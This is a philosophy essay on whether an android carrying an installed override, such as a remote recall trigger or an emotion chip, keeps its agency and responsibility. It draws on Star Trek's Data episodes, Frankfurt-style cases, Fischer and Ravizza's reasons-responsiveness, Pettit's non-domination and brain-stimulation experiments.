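# Does an Android with an Installed Override Have the Same Agency as an Unmodified Being?

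## The question and the two cases to be judged

The question is whether an android with an installed override has the same agency as a being that nobody has modified. An android is a robot in human form, and an *override* is a device or program, installed on purpose, that lets someone else determine what an agent does, feels or wants. Philosophers of action ask what separates an action from a mere movement, and philosophers who write on responsibility ask when people may fairly praise or blame someone for an action. Both questions arise for an android with an override.

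One answer is unlikely to fit every override, because the word covers very different devices. One override might control the android's limbs, while another might only make it angry. *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American television series about the crew of the starship *Enterprise*, has a story about each kind. Both stories concern Data, the ship's second officer, an android whose maker built him without emotions.

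### The recall signal and the carrier wave

"Brothers" first aired in October 1990. Parasites have infected a nine-year-old boy, and the *Enterprise* is rushing him to a starbase for treatment. On the way, as DeCandido (2012) recounts in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, Data stops talking in mid-sentence, goes to the bridge and answers nobody. He takes the helm and cuts off life support on the bridge, which forces everyone who needs air to leave. Then he imitates Captain Picard's voice to the computer and locks the crew out with a 54-word code. The crew disable the setting that would let him teleport off the bridge, so he arranges a cascade of force fields around himself and walks to the transporter room, past security guards who can't get near him.

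On the planet below, Data meets Noonien Soong, the elderly scientist who built him. Soong had summoned him with a homing device and now returns him to normal. Data remembers nothing after the sentence he broke off. He learns that he put the boy's life at risk only when Soong tells him how to reach the missing memories.

Soong's device is a *remote trigger*, an override that makes the agent carry out a set course of action once somebody activates it from outside. Soong is the *trigger-holder*, meaning whoever can activate the override, whether or not they built it. The signal fixed where Data had to go, but Data, or something using his abilities, worked out how to get there. The official summary, which a fan site reposts as TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, describes a "trance-like state", which suggests a sleepwalker, but a sleepwalker could not have outwitted the whole crew. DeCandido notes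 how much the takeover owed to Data's access as second officer and his skill as a mimic.

Viewers have disagreed about what consequences Data should face. In the comments under DeCandido's recap, one reader argues that Data has the rights of a sentient being and so must bear the responsibilities as well. Another replies that someone hacked his programming and made him act without knowledge or consent, and that a human in his position would face no consequences. DeCandido blames Soong for the kidnapping, but thinks Data is too great a security risk to stay third in command. Those two opinions are compatible, because Data could be blameless and still be unsafe to leave near the controls.

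The second story, "Descent", aired in two parts in June and September 1993. Its plot depends on an *emotion chip*, a device that produces or alters feelings, and through them motives. Either the agent or someone else may control it. Soong had made one for Data, but Data's brother Lore, an earlier android with the same face, stole it at the end of "Brothers" and had it put into his own head.

In the first part Data fights the Borg, part-machine beings who normally share a single mind. He feels anger for the first time and kills one of them. According to Lynch's review *Descent* (1993), Data then takes himself off duty to investigate, and admits to the ship's counsellor that standing over the body gave him something like pleasure. He tries to bring the anger back in a simulation and asks his closest friend, the engineer Geordi La Forge, to help remove its safety limits. La Forge refuses. Later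 a captured Borg switches on a device on its arm and asks Data whether it felt good to kill. Data objects that such pleasure would be unethical, then concedes that it did feel good and says he would kill La Forge to feel it again. He leaves the ship with the prisoner.

By the second part, Data is serving Lore, who leads a breakaway group of Borg and intends to destroy biological life. La Forge, now a prisoner, has seen a carrier wave running from Lore to Data. According to TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis* for this part, he theorizes that Lore is transmitting the negative part of his emotional program and that Data's ethical program is not working. Data is to perform an experiment on La Forge's brain that has a 60% mortality rate, according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha.

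Data can still reason, however. According to Lynch's review of the conclusion, *Descent, Part II* (1993), Data points out to Lore that the earlier tests damaged the brains of most of their subjects and that this one might kill La Forge. Lore answers that it may prevent further Borg deaths, and Data accepts the argument. The prisoners then send out a pulse that restores his ethical program. Data, who is about to destroy La Forge's brain cells, claims to see anomalous readings, postpones the procedure and lies to Lore about why. When Lore orders him to kill Picard, he refuses because it would be wrong. He then shoots Lore and shuts him down, knowing that he will lose his emotions as a result.

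The pulse did not affect the carrier wave. Lore could still turn Data's feelings up or down, and Data still begged for more of them, "like an addict" in TrekCore's synopsis. This matters for judging Data because it means he resisted while the emotional override was running. "Descent" therefore contains two interferences, one that added feelings and one that took away a check on them. How much each contributed is harder to say. Data was still citing ethics to the captured Borg when he gave in, which suggests that the feelings alone could explain much of why he did.

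*A Look Back at 'Descent'*, an anniversary article on StarTrek.com, attributes Data's conduct to Lore. Data himself tells La Forge that "emotions are responsible for what I did to you", which blames emotions but still acknowledges that he committed the act.

### The same chip, by choice

In *Star Trek Generations* (1994), by contrast, Data decides to install the emotion chip himself. It overwhelms him at first, and Screen Rant notes that his erratic emotions put La Forge's life at risk. According to Memory Alpha, the chip also fuses with his neural net, so he has to learn to live with feelings whether he likes it or not. By *First Contact* (1996) he can switch it on and off. In that film the Borg Queen captures him, turns the chip back on and tries to win him over with new sensations, but she fails, according to Memory Beta, an encyclopedia of licensed *Star Trek* fiction. By *Insurrection*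 (1998) he can remove the chip.

The last detail contradicts the first film, in which Data says that nobody can extract the chip. Seibold's *Data's Emotion Chip Created A Rift Between Brent Spiner & Star Trek's Writers* traces the change to the screenwriter's concern for audiences who had missed the earlier films. The contradiction is still useful because it gives us two versions of the case. Data chose the chip in both, but he can reverse that choice in only one.

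### Agency, autonomy and responsibility

*Agency* is both the capacity to act for one's own reasons and the exercise of that capacity in a particular act. A sleeping surgeon has the capacity but isn't exercising it. *Autonomy* is governing oneself by one's own values and motives. *Moral responsibility* is being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act. Most adults have all three most of the time, and people don't distinguish them in everyday talk.

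A person can have agency without autonomy, or both without being responsible for the outcome. A heroin user who hates his craving may plan carefully how to raise the money and whom to buy from. He is plainly an agent in doing so, but he is serving a motive he would be rid of if he could, so he lacks autonomy, at least in this part of his life. A host who puts sugar in a guest's tea, with no way of knowing that somebody has swapped the sugar for poison, has both agency and autonomy. She acts on hospitable values that are entirely her own, but nobody should blame her for the guest's death. A person can also be responsible for what happens after he has stopped exercising agency. A driver who feels himself nodding off and keeps going does nothing for a reason once he is asleep, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drive on.

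Someone who says that Data "had no agency" under an override may mean several things, some of which may be true and others false.

*Reasons-responsiveness* helps to describe how an override works. It is the degree to which a process that produces action would recognise and act on different reasons if they were present. In "Brothers", the process could change the means but not the end. When Data lost one route off the ship, he found another. He also knew about the sick boy before the signal came, but knowing this didn't change what he did.

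*Bypassing* means producing an act or attitude without going through the agent's own capacity to assess it. A carrier wave that produces anger bypasses its target, who has nothing to weigh, but an argument doesn't, because the listener can weigh it and reject it. Lore uses both on Data in "Descent", first the wave and then the argument about future Borg deaths, which makes that case harder to judge than "Brothers".

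The question involves an old dispute about freedom and determinism. *Determinism* is the thesis that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens, including choices. *Compatibilism* is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilism* denies this. A compatibilist can't object merely that the recall signal *caused* what Data did, because his ordinary programming also causes what he does, and a human's genes and upbringing are causes too. She has to object to how the override causes his behavior, and the obvious objections are bypassing and a loss of reasons-responsiveness. An incompatibilist who also accepts determinism will hold nobody responsible, with or without a device, though she can still ask whether an override takes away agency or autonomy.

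### Unmodified compared with whom?

"An unmodified being" could mean the same android without the override or an ordinary human. People switch from one meaning to the other, which changes the question.

A Data without the recall circuit would have the same maker, memories and character as the actual Data, so any difference in agency between them must come from the override. Comparing Data with Commander Riker, the ship's human first officer, brings in a second difference, because nobody designed Riker. Some philosophers think that a designed agent can't be responsible for anything, and on their view Data would fall short of Riker even if Soong had never installed the recall circuit. That may be right, but the difference would then be due to design rather than the override.

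Even comparing an android with its own unmodified state is complicated. Removing the recall circuit removes a vulnerability and, as far as anyone can tell, nothing else. Removing the emotion chip removes feelings, which an ordinary adult has and Data had wanted all his life. La Forge stops him from destroying the chip at the end of "Descent" for that reason. Data is unmodified without the chip, but it isn't obvious that he is better able to govern himself.

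Another view is that neither comparison makes sense, because no machine is an agent. On this view, a machine carries out instructions, and any purpose in its behaviour belongs to the people who wrote them. It understands nothing, and nothing matters to it. Talking about its reasons is a convenient shorthand, like saying that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer, and giving the machine a human form and a pleasant voice only makes the shorthand harder to resist. In the series, a judge rules that Data isn't Starfleet's property, but that ruling doesn't refute this view, because it concerns ownership.

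If the view is correct, the question about overrides does not arise. Soong's signal replaced one program with another, and there was no one there to lose control of himself. An override can diminish agency only if there is some to begin with. Asking how much agency it removes therefore requires assuming that the android has the mental capacities of an ordinary adult, meaning that it understands, deliberates, cares about things and can act on its conclusions. This assumption is made for the sake of argument and is not evidence that such a machine could exist. A reader who can't accept it may imagine a human with an implant instead, and most of the reasoning about the override will still apply.

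### What to ask about an override

A judge needs at least five facts about the device, and the *Star Trek* cases differ on nearly all of them.

| | "Brothers" | "Descent" | The later films |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it act on? | Movement and speech, using Data's skills | Feelings, with the ethical program also off for a time | Feelings |
| Is it active? | From the broken-off sentence until Soong restores him | Yes, at varying strength | Always at first, later only when switched on |
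| Who controls it? | Soong | Lore | At first nobody, then Data, briefly the Borg Queen |
| Does Data know of it? | No | In part | Yes |
| Can anyone remove it? | Unclear | It ends when Data deactivates Lore | At first no, later yes |

The first row probably matters most, and it is the easiest to get wrong. A device that moves the limbs doesn't change the agent's values, even if the resulting behaviour is dramatic. One that alters feelings may change what the agent wants while its behaviour still looks normal. A device could also act on values directly, and switching off an ethical program comes close to that.

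Control over a device comes in degrees. Soong could start the recall but couldn't limit it to Data, and the same signal also brought Lore, who Soong had believed was disassembled. In *Generations*, Data consents to the emotion chip but then can't control it, so consenting to a device doesn't guarantee control over it.

Data's knowledge of his own condition is difficult to judge in "Descent". He knows that Lore supplies his emotions, since he asks Lore for more. But when La Forge tells him that Lore is manipulating him, Data ignores it. As he locks his friends in their cell, he tells them, in Memory Alpha's transcription, "I am not your puppet any more." An android can know that a device is operating on it and still misjudge what the device is doing, so its claim to be free can't settle whether it is.

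DeCandido doesn't mention anyone removing the homing device from Data before he goes back to work, so a judge would want to know whether it is still there. In the licensed fiction that Memory Beta covers, Starfleet eventually orders the removal of Data's emotion chip and confiscates it, although it had been his own for years. A judge should therefore ask who has the power to remove a device, as well as whether it can be removed.

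## How to judge the android while the trigger is unused

The recall circuit in Data did nothing until Soong sent his signal. Data stood his watches, gave orders, and kept or broke his promises without it. Someone might still argue that the circuit mattered because Soong could have used it to control Data at any time. On this view, Data was never free to do anything that Soong seriously opposed, and nobody should praise or blame him for what he could not avoid.

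This argument relies on the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. People appeal to it when they say "I had no choice". In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case with an override that is never triggered, in which the principle seems to give the wrong answer.

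### Frankfurt's hidden intervener

Frankfurt starts with ordinary threats. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a severe penalty unless he does it. If Jones is too stubborn for any threat to move him, the threat has no bearing on his responsibility. If it terrifies him so much that he forgets his own decision and obeys, he isn't responsible for the act. But Jones might also be a reasonable man who would have given in if he had decided otherwise, but who acts only on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks this man is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, because the threat isn't why he acted.

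A critic can reply that the reasonable Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt changes the example:

1. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black watches while Jones makes up his mind. He knows from experience that Jones's face twitches when he is about to choose one way and never when he is about to choose the other.
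3. If Jones is about to choose the wrong way, Black will make him choose and act as Black wishes. He might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain. Readers may supply whatever method they think would really leave Jones no alternative.
4. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to do what Black wants. Black does nothing.

Jones could not have avoided the act, but Frankfurt says he bears "precisely the same moral responsibility" as he would have without Black. Everything would have happened the same way if Black had not been there. Frankfurt admits that it was still up to Jones whether he acted on his own or because Black made him.

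In an android version, Soong wants a visit from Data and sets the recall to fire only if Data is about to decide against coming. He also writes Data a letter. Data reads it, wants to meet the man who made him, and leaves at once, breaking a promise to La Forge. The recall never fires. La Forge can blame Data for the broken promise just as much as he could blame a human friend with no override.

That verdict assumes the arrangement played no part in Data's thinking. If he knows about it, he may go because he fears what his body would do on the way if Soong had to force him. He would then resemble the terrified Jones, or at least somebody who gives in to a threat after thinking it over, even though the trigger hasn't fired. A judge should therefore ask whether the trigger was part of the android's reasons for acting, as well as whether anyone activated it.

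### Looking at the process that produced the act

If having alternatives isn't what makes Jones responsible, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer the most developed account of what does.

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, distinguishes two kinds of control using the example of a car whose steering has a hidden fault. The driver wants to turn right and does so, and the steering works normally. If he had tried to turn any other way, the car would still have gone right. The driver has *guidance control* because he steers the car to the right for his own reasons. He lacks *regulative control*, which is the power to make it go somewhere else. In Fischer's view, responsibility requires only guidance control, which a driver who swerves right because he sneezed doesn't have.

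Fischer tests whether someone had guidance control by looking at the process that actually produced the act, which he calls the "mechanism". He imagines that process staying the same while the reasons change, and asks whether the person would have acted differently if given a good reason to. Jones acted on ordinary practical reasoning. If Black had stepped in, brain stimulation would have produced the act instead, which is a different mechanism. So we can't judge how well Jones's own reasoning was working by what the stimulation would have made him do.

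The test needs a standard, since nobody responds to every good reason. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, consider three grades of reasons-responsiveness:

| Grade | What must be true of the process that produced the act | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises it, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice | Too demanding |
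| Moderate | The agent recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least some situation | The right grade |
| Weak | There is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it | Too easy to meet |

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper about autism that also sets out the theory, uses shoplifters to illustrate the two faulty grades, strong and weak responsiveness. One shoplifter knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but steals anyway. He saw a sufficient reason not to steal and ignored it, so he isn't strongly responsive, yet he is obviously to blame. Another would put the goods back only if a teenager at the café next door happened to be reading the novel *Ham on Rye*. He is weakly responsive, but hardly anyone would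 call him responsible on that basis.

The moderate grade requires more for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The agent must see how reasons fit together and understand that if one reason is good enough, a stronger one is too. Fischer and Ravizza suggest imagining an interview in which somebody asks the agent about real and invented situations, then checks whether the answers form a pattern that an outsider could understand, given the agent's own values and beliefs. For acting on reasons, a single case is enough, because Fischer and Ravizza think that a process that can turn one sufficient reason into action can do the same with others.

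That last claim is open to doubt. Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, imagined a man whose agoraphobia keeps him from his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run outside if his house caught fire. It seems odd to conclude from this that he could have attended the wedding.

Data's decision to visit Soong doesn't raise this difficulty, because his ordinary reasoning responds to ordinary reasons. If someone asked him whether he would still leave if a sick child needed the ship, he would say no, explain why, and act accordingly. He would do so whether or not there was an idle circuit elsewhere in his head.

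This is true at least if the circuit isn't part of the mechanism. Fischer gives no general rule for telling mechanisms apart and relies on our sense of the clear cases. It seems sensible to exclude the circuit here, because it contributed nothing to this visit. If a judge instead counted everything inside Data as one mechanism, that mechanism would fail the test under Soong's arrangement, because giving Data a good reason to stay would only set off the recall. Data would then be judged unresponsive because of a part that played no role in the visit.

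Fischer also requires that the mechanism behind the behaviour be the agent's own, because secret brain stimulation could produce behaviour that responds well to reasons. He thinks an agent makes a mechanism his own partly through his beliefs about himself, such as seeing himself as the source of what he does. While the trigger is idle, Data can truthfully see himself that way. Data is mistaken only if he concludes that nobody could ever take control of him.

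### The dilemma defence

The best-known objection to Frankfurt concerns how Black can tell when to act. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each developed a version, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) presents it as a dilemma about the twitch.

If the twitch, or its absence, settles what Jones will choose, then something determined his choice before he made it, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he is responsible. Frankfurt can't assume that he is, because whether determined people are responsible is part of the dispute. If the twitch usually predicts his choice, but not always, Jones could still choose differently at the last moment, so he had an alternative. Either way, the example doesn't give us a person who is clearly both responsible and unable to do otherwise.

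Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, answers by asking the incompatibilist to accept a weaker claim. In his version, determinism is true and Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones involuntarily raises his left eyebrow if he is going to vote for the Democrat, as Black wants, and his right eyebrow if he is going to vote for the Republican. His left eyebrow goes up, so the chip stays idle. At this point, Fischer asks the incompatibilist to agree only that if Jones isn't responsible, this is not because he lacked an alternative. Fischer argues separately about whether determinism excuses Jones for some other reason.

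Jones could still have raised the other eyebrow. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom", too weak to make anyone responsible, because an involuntary twitch isn't something a person does. Not everyone accepts this reply. *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, subtitled "The Defense Prevails", responds to an earlier version of it.

Derk Pereboom, who thinks the sign need not determine anything, addresses the other half of the dilemma. His character Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction, and only a forceful moral reason could change his mind. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and he might cheat even if it did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if it detects such a reason occurring to him. None occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Joe could not have chosen honestly, because he would first have needed the thought that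 sets off the device. But until he decided, that thought could still have occurred to him, so nothing earlier determined what he would do.

Critics answer that the absence of the thought over the whole period might still add up to a determining cause. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* helps Pereboom here by distinguishing choices settled by a single earlier moment from choices settled only by all the earlier moments together. Kane's argument defeats Frankfurt's strategy if a free choice must be left unsettled even by all the earlier moments together, but not if it is enough that no single moment settles it.

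The argument has gone on for decades. Fischer concedes that nobody has produced a case beyond controversy, and reports that some journals have stopped publishing papers on the subject. *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015) reports that Widerker now thinks the principle he long defended is probably false. Fischer's modest conclusion seems good enough for judging an android. Data may have an excuse for breaking his promise to La Forge, but it would be strange if a circuit that had no influence on him excused him.

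### A trigger that doesn't watch

Most remote triggers wouldn't raise the dilemma. Black monitors Jones and will act only if Jones is about to disobey, but Soong's actual device in "Brothers" doesn't monitor Data. It fires when Soong sends the signal, for Soong's own reasons, regardless of what Data is deciding.

This makes the idle recall circuit less of a threat to Data's alternatives than Black is to Jones's. The circuit takes away only Data's power to ignore the signal when it comes. When there is no signal, he can take the helm or hand it to somebody else, and nothing would stop him from doing either. He therefore meets the principle of alternate possibilities as well as anyone on the ship does, and even a judge who rejects Frankfurt's argument can hold him responsible.

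Frankfurt's argument becomes necessary when someone ties the trigger to the android's choices. The trigger-holder might watch the android, or software in the device might watch it on his behalf. The trigger could also be tied to the android's choices without any watching. *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case* (Ginet and Palmer, 2010) describes an example by Mele and David Robb in which a process inside a person will cause a certain decision at a precise time unless he makes that same decision on his own at that time. This process doesn't rely on a prior sign of what he will decide, such as a twitch, so someone using the dilemma defence has no such sign to question.

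An engineer could set up Data in the same way, with a program that at noon will produce the decision to visit Soong unless Data is just then making that decision himself. If he is, Mele and Robb would hold him responsible for it, since the program played no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual objection that a process which closes off every alternative is hard to distinguish from one that determines the choice. Anyone who makes this objection about the android has to explain why the decision should be attributed to a program that didn't produce it.

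### Is the device an obstacle or part of the android?

A recall circuit also differs from Black in its location. Black is another person, though Fischer's version gives him a chip in Jones's head, whereas Soong built the circuit into Data along with everything else. This difference matters for another defence of the principle of alternate possibilities, according to which Jones could have done otherwise all along.

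Kadri Vihvelin is a compatibilist, but in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* she calls Frankfurt's defense of compatibilism a bad one. In a later article, "Free Will Demystified", she argues that abilities are like the dispositions of ordinary objects. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. If it is wrapped in enough padding, it won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile; the padding only *masks* this. David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a glass and would make it unbreakable the instant anything struck it. Until then he leaves it alone, so it is as fragile as any other glass. Philosophers call such a protector a *fink*.

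For Vihvelin, Black is like the sorcerer. He would stop Jones from choosing otherwise, but he hasn't changed the features of Jones's mind that make Jones able to choose. On her view, Jones therefore keeps the ability to choose otherwise, and Frankfurt hasn't described a responsible person who lacked it.

In an article on this "new dispositionalism", the philosopher Randolph Clarke objected that it may not account for the ability people were asking about. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference between having a skill and being able to use it now. Tim knows how to drive, but he can't drive now because he is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. When La Forge asks whether Data could have stayed on the ship, he is presumably asking about that afternoon, not about Data's general ability to stay on ships.

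The android is a harder case because its override is part of it, whereas the sorcerer is outside the glass. Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, have argued that a thing's own makeup can't act as a fink. On their view, a glass that would harden itself whenever something struck it was never fragile. Clarke disagreed in "Intrinsic Finks", arguing that a thing can have a disposition and also contain whatever would remove it.

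Both answers cause trouble for Vihvelin's defence when the circuit monitors Data's choices. If Choi is right, Data lacks the ability to refuse a visit when the monitor is inside him, but keeps it if Soong does the same job from orbit with a transmitter. His responsibility would then depend on where Soong put the hardware. If Clarke is right, Data keeps the disposition wherever the hardware is. But people can then also keep a disposition despite an internal obstacle, and the man with agoraphobia may count as able to attend the wedding. Ability in this sense can't be all we care about when we decide whom to blame.

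The device's function is a better guide than its location to whether it is an obstacle or part of the android. A woman might have both a cochlear implant and a tracking tag inside her body, but the implant is part of how she hears, while the tag plays no part in anything she does. An idle recall circuit resembles the tag, because Data doesn't use it to weigh reasons and an engineer could remove it without changing how Data weighs them. For purposes of praise and blame, it is therefore an obstacle, even though it is inside him.

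The answer would be less clear if the code that carries out the recall also helped Data consider ordinary requests. Removing the override would then change how he thinks, and the android could not be separated from the device. The answer also depends on why someone is asking. A security officer deciding whether to give Data the command codes needs to know what the whole android, including the circuit, might do.

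### Power that nobody uses

None of this shows that an idle trigger takes away any agency. Most people would still refuse to have one installed, even if its holder were a saint. A theory by the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit would explain why.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, because he lives as he likes only so long as his master lets him. He therefore defines freedom as *non-domination*, rather than as the absence of interference. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at his own discretion and nothing makes him take account of the other's interests, even if he never interferes. On this definition, Soong dominates Data from the day he finishes the circuit.

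How much the holder dominates the android depends largely on the holder's discretion over the trigger. If the trigger could fire only with a court's approval, the android could contest the application, and the holder would go to prison for misusing it, the holder would dominate the android much less, even if the device itself were the same.

Pettit later supported his view with an argument about flattery. Suppose a powerful man will block one of your options unless he likes you, so you charm him and he leaves it open. If freedom were only the absence of interference, you would have made yourself free by grovelling, which Pettit finds absurd. An android that had learned to keep its maker in a good mood would be in the same position, so never having been recalled would be poor evidence that it was free.

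Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, political philosophers who defend freedom as the absence of prevention, replied that they can explain the slave without Pettit's definition. They count the combinations of actions open to a person and weight each one by how likely someone is to prevent it. The flatterer can take the option he wanted, but he can't also tell the powerful man what he thinks of him, so he is less free than he looks. In their view, power over someone usually reduces his freedom because it usually makes some interference likely, but if there is no chance of interference, he has lost no freedom.

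Kramer illustrates this with a gentle giant, a man so strong and clever that he could rule his neighbours. He has no wish to and goes off to live alone. Pettit's definition seems to imply that the giant makes the villagers unfree merely because he could come back. Kramer thinks they are as free as before.

For most triggers the dispute matters less than it appears to, because a small risk grows with time. Suppose the chance that Soong activates the recall on any given day is one in ten thousand. Over thirty years, the chance that he does it at least once is

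1 − 0.9999^(30 × 365) ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. An android with that trigger can be nearly certain of finishing today's shift, but it can't count on thirty uninterrupted years. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Pettit that the trigger reduces its freedom, since it makes long combinations of actions insecure.

They still disagree about a holder who would certainly never use the device. Pettit's explanation of why that would be objectionable is attractive, since the android would be right to resent having to rely on somebody's good character, but it isn't an explanation in terms of agency. If Soong's only transmitter broke beyond repair, light years away, Pettit would have to say that Data had just become freer, although nothing in Data had changed. Data would still reason about the same things, and equally well, but his standing in relation to Soong would be different.

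### Which kind of sameness survives

An android with an unused trigger can therefore have the same agency as its unmodified twin, both as a capacity and in each act. It is also equally responsible for its acts, provided that fear of the trigger didn't produce them. But on Pettit's view it is less independent whenever the trigger's holder has unchecked power over it, and on Carter and Kramer's view whenever there is a real chance that the holder will use the trigger.

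Autonomy is harder to settle, because it depends on what the android knows. Before "Brothers", Data had never heard of the signal and couldn't have shaped his life around it, so he governed himself as fully as he would have without the circuit. Once he knows about it, if he turns down a command because he is afraid of hurting people, the choice may come from values that are entirely his own. But if he stops disagreeing with Soong because Soong might summon him, he has let Soong's power decide what he will say, even though the trigger is still unused.

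Once Data knows about the recall, he also has new duties. If he neglects them, he may be to blame for what happens during a recall, as a drowsy driver is for his crash. He can still sincerely promise to look after a sick child on the way to a starbase, but he ought to mention the recall and make sure somebody else can take the helm.

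## How to judge an act when the trigger takes over the body

It is hard to say why Data took the ship after Soong sent the signal. Soong wanted Data to visit him, but that was Soong's reason, and Data knew nothing about it.

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the question "Why did you do that?" to pick out intentional action. Someone acts intentionally when it makes sense to ask him this and to expect a reason of his own. The question doesn't apply if he didn't know he was doing it, or if he found out only by noticing it, as a patient notices his leg kick when a doctor taps his knee. The explanation for the kick involves a tendon and the spinal cord, not anything the patient wanted or believed.

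People usually don't count a movement as somebody's act when it bypassed his reasons. If somebody shoves a man into a shop window, his weight breaks the glass regardless of what he thinks. Criminal law draws a similar line by requiring a voluntary act.

An outside force can also move the body by acting on the brain. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, applied electric current to the brains of awake patients. When he stimulated the part of the cortex that controls movement, an arm or leg might move, and one woman said "my leg moved itself", according to Psych Web's *Brain Stimulation*. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado describes a patient whose right hand closed into a fist whenever the current was on. Delgado warned him that the current was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight. He couldn't, and said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity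 is stronger than my will."

If Soong's signal had clenched Data's fist and swung his arm like this, nobody would say that Data hit a guard. But some of Penfield's patients could suppress the movement, and someone who can stop his arm but lets it swing has made a choice, even if he didn't start the swing.

### Feeling like an agent

Unlike the patient who knew that the movement wasn't his, another of Delgado's patients thought he was moving of his own accord. Stimulation deep in his brain made him turn his head and slowly move his body from side to side, as if he were looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days, and whenever he asked what the patient was doing, the patient gave a sensible answer, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise."

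The man therefore answered Anscombe's question, but his answer may have been false. Delgado couldn't tell whether the current had turned the man's head and the man had then made up a reason, or whether it had made him hallucinate a noise and he had turned to look. He might have given the same answer in either case, but only in the second did he act, and he did so for a mistaken reason.

Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, examined an area on the brain's inner surface that helps prepare movements. They had placed electrodes in 13 epilepsy patients to plan their surgery, and stimulated 299 sites while the patients named pictures. Stimulation had some effect at 129 sites, and at 81 of these the patient visibly moved. At 15 sites, in four patients, it produced an "urge" to move or a feeling that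 a movement was about to happen. At six sites, in three patients, it produced the feeling of a movement that did not occur. One of these patients said he could feel his arm moving.

The urge a patient felt was a poor guide to what the stimulation would make the body do. When Fried and colleagues raised the current, it sometimes produced the movement the patient had felt an urge to make. But at one site, 4 milliamperes gave a patient an urge to move her right leg inward, and 5 milliamperes rotated her right shoulder instead. At other sites, the urge never turned into a movement, however much they raised the current.

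Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, went further and showed that the feeling of moving and the movement itself can each occur without the other. Their seven patients were awake during surgery to remove brain tumours. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong intention or desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. With more current, they believed they had moved or talked, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, nearer the front, made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved.

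Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce a desire to move without any movement, or a movement the patient doesn't notice. Discover's *Found a Part of the Brain That Makes You Want to Move* reports that a 76-year-old man, asked whether he had moved, said he hadn't but that he "had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth". According to Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, another patient wanted to lick his lips and, after a stronger current, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?", though he had said nothing. A man whose premotor cortex was stimulated bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

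Yong adds that the parietal patients felt these desires as their own, whereas Fried's patients felt urges that seemed to go beyond their will. The difference is less clear in the words that Fried and colleagues recorded, since most of their patients' reports mention only an "urge" and one a "strong urge". Both groups were also very small. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one of Desmurget's parietal patients had a tumour close to the stimulated site, which might have changed how that part of the brain was organised.

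A few clear cases show that people can feel they have acted when they haven't, and can move without feeling anything. They can also be wrong about whether they have stopped. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients were moving a hand on purpose when stimulation stopped it. When the current went to the premotor cortex, they didn't realise that the hand had stopped. Stimulating a nearby area that handles touch also stopped the hand, but didn't alter their awareness in the same way.

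The parietal patients were made to want to move, which is different from deciding to move. The 76-year-old wanted to roll his tongue but didn't. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* therefore goes too far when it describes results like these as artificially enforced "conscious will". People can also judge their own agency more reliably in ordinary life than in an operating theatre. In healthy people, as *From Freedom From to Freedom To* notes, the sense of being an agent normally goes along with voluntary movement.

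What Data felt on the bridge can't settle whether he was in control, because the signal might have been moving him even if he had felt fully in charge. A judge needs to know how the signal produced his actions.

### Whose plan was it?

Whatever took over Data dealt with each obstacle as the crew put it in his way, using a forged voice to do so. None of these patients outwitted anyone like that. Outwitting the crew is much closer to what we ordinarily call acting than a fist closing is.

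Delgado thought it very unlikely that an experimenter could use electricity to steer an animal through a task chosen in advance, even one as simple as opening a gate. The experimenter could make the animal want to press a lever, but could not make it perform the movements for pressing the lever unless it wanted to.

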